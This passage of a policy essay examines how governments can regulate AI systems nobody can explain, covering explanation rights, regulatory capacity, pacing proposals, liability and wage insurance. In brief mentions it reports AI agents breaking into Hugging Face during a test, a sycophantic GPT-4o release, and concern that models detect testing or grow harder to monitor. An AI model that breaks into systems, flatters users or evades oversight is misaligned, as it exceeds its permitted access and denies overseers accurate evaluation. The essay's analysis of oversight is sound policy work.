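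Interpretability can also make models more capable. Potts gives the example of how transformers track word order. Researchers studied the limits of the original method and found better ones, which helped make very long prompts possible. Researchers also discovered the "induction head", a part of a transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. That discovery helped them design better models of a different type. Potts would like the field to produce more improvements like these and depend less on AI safety for its purpose.

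Such improvements speed up both sides of Amodei's race. Suppose a reliable scan is six years away and extremely powerful AI is three, so people would have powerful AI without the scan for three years. If a discovery brings the scan forward by two years and powerful AI by one, this dangerous period shrinks to two years. If it brings both forward by two years, the period still lasts three years but starts two years sooner, which leaves less time to prepare in other ways. Nobody has measured how much interpretability speeds up the development of more capable models, so it is unclear which case is more realistic.

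## Can regulators act on systems that no one can explain?

Regulators can tax the owners of an AI system, make companies pay for the damage it causes and order it off the market even if no one can explain how it works. They find it much harder to decide in advance whether a model is safe to release, or to prove afterwards why it caused harm. These tasks also take skilled staff and access to the models, and few regulators have both.

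### Too early to know, too late to change

Timing is a problem even with technologies that engineers understand. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described the dilemma now named after him. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so many businesses and households depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Early research can't fully solve this because, as the UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a new technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after people have built it into products and used it widely.

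Chesterman (2023) applied the dilemma to AI and concluded that the question is when to regulate, not whether. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it is opaque, developers change it quickly, and it spreads across many sectors, where one failure can set off others. Regulators take longer to discover harms when a system is opaque, and its fast spread means that people depend on it sooner. As a result, regulators may never have both knowledge and control at the same time.

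The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

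Collingridge advised worrying less about predicting a technology's effects and more about keeping the ability to change course. To see why this can be worthwhile, suppose there is a 20% chance that some kind of AI system causes $4 billion of harm a year. A safeguard would prevent all of it but costs $1 billion a year, and a two-year study would show whether the harm is real.

Over ten years, a permanent requirement would cost $10 billion and prevent $8 billion of harm on average, for a net loss of $2 billion. If regulators wait for the study, they have a 20% chance of saving a net $3 billion a year for the remaining eight years, which is worth $4.8 billion on average. If they require the safeguard at once and drop it after two years unless the study finds harm, they lose $0.4 billion on average during the study and then gain the same $4.8 billion.

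Waiting looks slightly better, but only if the safeguard costs no more later. If companies have integrated the system widely by then, adding the safeguard might cost $3 billion a year.

| Policy | Average gain if a late safeguard costs $1 billion a year | Average gain if it costs $3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Require the safeguard permanently | −$2 billion | −$2 billion |
| Wait two years, then require it if the harm is real | $4.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
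| Require it now, drop it after two years if the harm isn't real | $4.4 billion | $4.4 billion |

A temporary rule protects regulators against the cost of acting late. Its average gain falls from $4.4 billion to $1.2 billion if the system is so opaque that the study takes six years instead of two.

Collingridge found that competition, scale, long lead times and entrenched positions make a mature technology hard to change. Software has short lead times, which is why OpenAI could replace the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. But competition and scale still make AI systems hard to withdraw. A company that withdraws a model may lose customers to its rivals, and a hospital that has dismissed its medical typists can't easily go back to them. A regulator would not have to understand the model to require such a hospital to keep a working alternative.

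### What a refused customer can demand

Some laws already require companies to explain automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, whose credit score was good, wanted to know why. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data protection law by failing to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the EU's highest court what the firm had to hand over.

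The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on automated credit assessment in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not an adequate explanation. The explanation must be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", according to the judgment, as quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen.

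A firm also can't withhold information just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling therefore deals well with secrecy and a lack of technical skill, two reasons a borrower might not understand a refusal, but less well with complexity, because no judge can order a firm to provide an explanation that nobody has.

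A firm that uses a large neural network can still comply in part by changing one entry in the customer's record, running the model again and reporting whether the answer changes. This is behavioural testing applied to a single person, and it doesn't require understanding how the model works.

The ruling is already binding on courts throughout the EU, but it concerns only automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions that people make using the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and lending. The organisation using the system has to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. An employer might comply by telling an applicant that software ranked them 140th out of 200 and that a recruiter read only the top 20 applications. The applicant would still not know why the software ranked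 them so low.

The start date of Article 86 is unclear. The 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it applies only to systems that the postponed rules define.

American lenders have had a similar duty since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific main reasons, and "you did not reach the required score" isn't specific enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, said that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving reasons. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but lenders would still have the duty because it comes from the statute.

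### When the explanation doesn't match the model

An explanation that a company produces after a decision can be accurate about one applicant but wrong about the model. Suppose a lender's network has in effect learned to score applicants by multiplying their number of late payments by their number of recent house moves, then by ten, and the lender refuses anyone who scores more than 50. An applicant with two late payments and three moves scores 60. One fewer late payment would bring the score down to 30, and one fewer move would bring it down to 40, so the lender reasonably reports that late payments were the main reason.

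A late payment adds 30 points for this applicant but nothing for someone who has never moved. The applicant could also follow the lender's advice and still fail, because one late payment and six moves bring the score back to 60. Anyone who knew the rule would see this immediately, but nobody knows the rule a real network follows. For a network with 40 inputs, the lender would have to examine 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three to see which inputs matter only in combination.

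A company could also design a model to mislead anyone who tries to explain it. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods of explanation, create many artificial variations of a person's record and test how the model responds. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a system that discriminated by race on real records but recognised most of the artificial ones and treated them fairly. The explanations then often gave harmless factors as the reasons for its decisions.

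An authority could catch this trick by running the model on real records and comparing the results for different groups. It would need the version of the model that made the decisions, but companies often replace their models. A rule requiring lenders to keep old versions and the data they used would therefore be a valuable addition to a right to an explanation.

These laws help people only when an AI system has contributed to a decision about them. They don't help someone who believes a chatbot's false answer, or a graduate whose first job no longer exists because an employer automated the work before advertising it.

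### Information, staff, powers and time

A public authority has to investigate wider harms on everyone's behalf. To do so, it needs enough regulatory capacity, meaning the information, skilled staff, legal powers and time to oversee AI. The main bodies in the EU, Britain and the United States have very different strengths.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
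| Access to models | Can demand it | Depends on companies' goodwill | Depends on companies' goodwill |
| Staff | About 36 to 40 in its safety unit | More than 100 technical staff | Small, with no permanent director |
| Budget | Tight enough to hamper enforcement | £66 million a year before an increase in October 2026 | $10 million a year |
| Penalties | Fines and removal from the market | None | None |

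The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the 'substantive enforcement' stage"), an article by 高 (2026) in the business news outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

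A large fine deters a company only if it expects to get caught. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and therefore a maximum fine of €600 million, could save €200 million by skipping a safety measure. If the AI Office detected half of such violations and always imposed the maximum, the average penalty would be €300 million and the measure would be worth keeping. If it detected one in ten, the average penalty would be €60 million and the developer would save money by breaking the law.

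Detection requires staff, and the unit responsible had 36 when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times later put the number at about 40. If 36 people each work 220 days a year, and a thorough evaluation occupies ten people for six weeks, they can complete about 26 evaluations a year, provided they do nothing else. Ten developers that each updated a model every two months would produce 60 updates a year.

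The AI Office has started by asking developers for information, and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

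Regulators who question companies can learn only what the companies know and are willing to report accurately. In an open letter, several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify these declarations, for instance by checking how much computing power a company used and whether its test results are correct, neither of which requires an explanation of the model.

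The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, the stage at which some of the most alarming incidents have occurred. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a test, so it fell into what Uuk calls a murky area. Brando Benifei, a member of parliament who helped steer the Act into law, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post.

Britain has nearly the opposite combination. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, and access to leading models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting skilled people despite paying less than companies. But the institute can't compel a company to share a model, and they warn that its access is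 under threat.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an extra £120 million for the institute but doesn't state the period it covers. If the money is spread over three years, the annual budget will rise from £66 million to £106 million. Extra funding won't create the powers that Britain lacks, however. The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's approach. The missing measures include a legal power to obtain models, independent checks of companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reports and a power to stop a dangerous system.

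The United States has the leading companies but the weakest of the three bodies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI considered buying an interpretability startup for more than 500 times CAISSI's annual budget.

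In April 2026, the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear politicians could alter or suppress its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

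American regulators crash-test cars and publish the results, which buyers can use for years because the car stays the same. An AI developer, however, may update its model before evaluators have finished writing about the last version. Time may therefore be the hardest part of regulatory capacity for a government to increase. Governments can hire more people and pass new laws, but evaluators can keep up only if developers release models more slowly or testing becomes much faster.

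### The rules in force, and those still to come

The EU has postponed part of its AI Act. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the original rules were due to start, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

| Date | What applies under the amended AI Act |
|---|---|
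| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that develop general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most rules on disclosing AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that creates sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material, and the deadline for older systems to mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | Most rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
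| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that stand-alone high-risk systems include those used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Many decisions about loans and jobs therefore fall under rules that companies won't have to follow for another year. When the rules start, some users will also have to assess a system's effects on people's rights before they deploy it. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact.

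In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report on new models, and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.005% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither law requires a company to explain how its model produces an answer.

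Federal oversight of the leading models depends mainly on voluntary cooperation. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a new process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, though many of its details are confidential. In September, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration hasn't said how it will check whether they comply. A House committee has advanced a bill to put the federal AI security centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would make it harder for a later administration to close the centre, but a legal basis alone would not give the centre the power to demand models.

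### Proposals to slow the pace

Some employees of AI companies want governments to give evaluators more time. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

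In November, Amodei made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit the models to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

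A 90-day wait would give evaluators time to use existing methods but not to invent better ones. They could replay old conversations, attack the safeguards and look inside the model for signs that it detects when it is being tested. Anthropic's interpretability team expects some of its new research to take 6 to 18 months to help with safety. If the wait were added to the schedule of a company that now produces a much stronger model every nine months, the company would produce one every year. That would slow development by a quarter, which could still matter a great deal to an authority with 36 evaluators.

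Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. The accusation has some basis in economics, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers, as California's SB 53 does for its heaviest duties.

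Regulators would find it harder to deal with capture through expertise, in which evaluators who rely on a developer's engineers for information may come to see risks as those engineers do. Opacity makes this worse, because an official who can't check the engineers' judgement has to decide whether to trust it. Paying evaluators from public funds, moving them regularly between companies and publishing their findings would all help, and none of these measures depends on progress in interpretability.

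Safety advocates have also criticised Anthropic, but for proposing rules they consider too weak. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, in The Next Web, reported that advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

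When nobody can explain a model, lawmakers largely decide whether it can be sold by choosing who has to prove what in court. Suppose a model passes 30,000 independent tests. It could still have a failure rate of up to about one in 10,000. If the company has to prove that the rate is below one in a million, these results are not enough, and the model stays off the market. If the government has to prove that the rate is above one in a million, the same results don't show that either, so the company can sell the model.

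### Proving that a model caused harm

Someone who sues a company for negligence usually has to show that it was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. Both are harder to prove when no one can explain how the model works. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, so the victim doesn't have to find a mistake in the model's design or training. Interest in such rules is growing. Some members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability provisions to the AI Act, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee includes liability and redress among the gaps it lists for Britain.

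Victims would still have to show that the system's output caused their loss. This is easy if an AI agent deletes a company's accounts. It is harder if illness was already common among the people who asked a chatbot about their medicines. Suppose ten million people do so in a year and 3,000 of them have a dangerous reaction, when only 2,000 would have had one without the chatbot's advice. The chance that the chatbot caused any particular reaction is:

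(3,000 − 2,000) ÷ 3,000 = about 33%

Suppose 3,000 patients sue a company over reactions, and its chatbot caused 1,000 of them. If each claim has only a one-in-three chance of being valid, a court that requires a probability above 50% would reject them all. If the court instead made the company pay a third of each patient's loss, the company would pay for about as much harm as the chatbot caused, but the victims would receive too little and other patients would receive money for reactions it hadn't caused. Researchers could estimate the one-third share by comparing users with similar non-users, without looking inside the model. Conversation records could allow more accurate payments, since they might show which patients had received bad advice.

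Strict liability works best when a few people suffer large losses. If a biased shopping assistant costs each of 20 million customers $3, the total is $60 million, but nobody will go to court over $3. A regulator or a group lawsuit would have to act for all of them. A small company might also go bankrupt before paying its victims, which is why lawmakers sometimes require insurance for dangerous activities.

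### Matching the tools to the three harms

Several other tools need even less knowledge of the model.

| Tool | What an authority has to know | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | How the model is likely to behave | False information |
| Strict liability | That an output caused a loss | Harmful errors, and careless automation |
| Disclosure | What the company's own records contain | All three harms, indirectly |
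| Income support | Who has lost work or pay | Job losses |
| Taxes on profits or wealth | Who earns and owns what | Concentration of wealth |
| Competition law | Prices, mergers and market shares | Concentration of wealth |

Income support is simplest if a government doesn't ask why someone lost a job. Wage insurance, for example, pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages. If someone's pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 and the insurance covers half the difference, they receive $7,500 a year. For 100,000 such workers, the cost is $750 million a year. If the government paid only people displaced by AI, officials would have to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates, trade and bad management, which economists have not been able to do even with millions of payroll records. Britain plans to spend £10 million a year on studying how AI will change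 jobs. The research could help it choose which training to fund, but the government need not wait for the results before supporting people who are out of work.

Governments can also tax the owners of AI companies whether or not anyone understands the models. Tax officials need to know about profits, payments between subsidiaries and who owns the shares. These taxes have familiar problems, since owners can move profits abroad and a tax on capital can discourage investment that would raise wages. Similarly, a competition authority reviewing a merger has to consider what customers could buy instead. If a leading developer wanted to buy an interpretability company, the authority could approve the deal on the condition that the developer keep selling the company's tools to rivals.

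Disclosure supports all of these tools. Developers already keep records of how much people use their models, what they charge and which faults they have found, though most publish little of this. A law could require them to publish these records or give them to regulators, but it could not make them disclose what they don't know, such as why a model gave a particular wrong answer.

Regulators have the fewest good substitutes for understanding an AI system when the risk is false information. Since August 2026, EU rules have required companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to label certain AI-generated material. A label shows where a text came from, but not whether it is accurate. The European Commission has also classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a law on the responsibilities of online platforms. OpenAI therefore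 has to assess and reduce risks to elections, children and basic rights. But the law does not regulate how developers build or train the underlying models, as the policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald points out.

Governments also have to be more careful with falsehoods than with the other harms, because an authority that could order a chatbot to stop spreading them could misuse that power to suppress criticism. It would be safer for regulators to limit how often a model may invent citations or medical facts, and to leave political opinions alone. Independent testers could check compliance by looking up the facts. They would miss rare errors, and although a late payment can make up for a year of support that a displaced worker missed, money won't restore the health of a patient who took the wrong dose.
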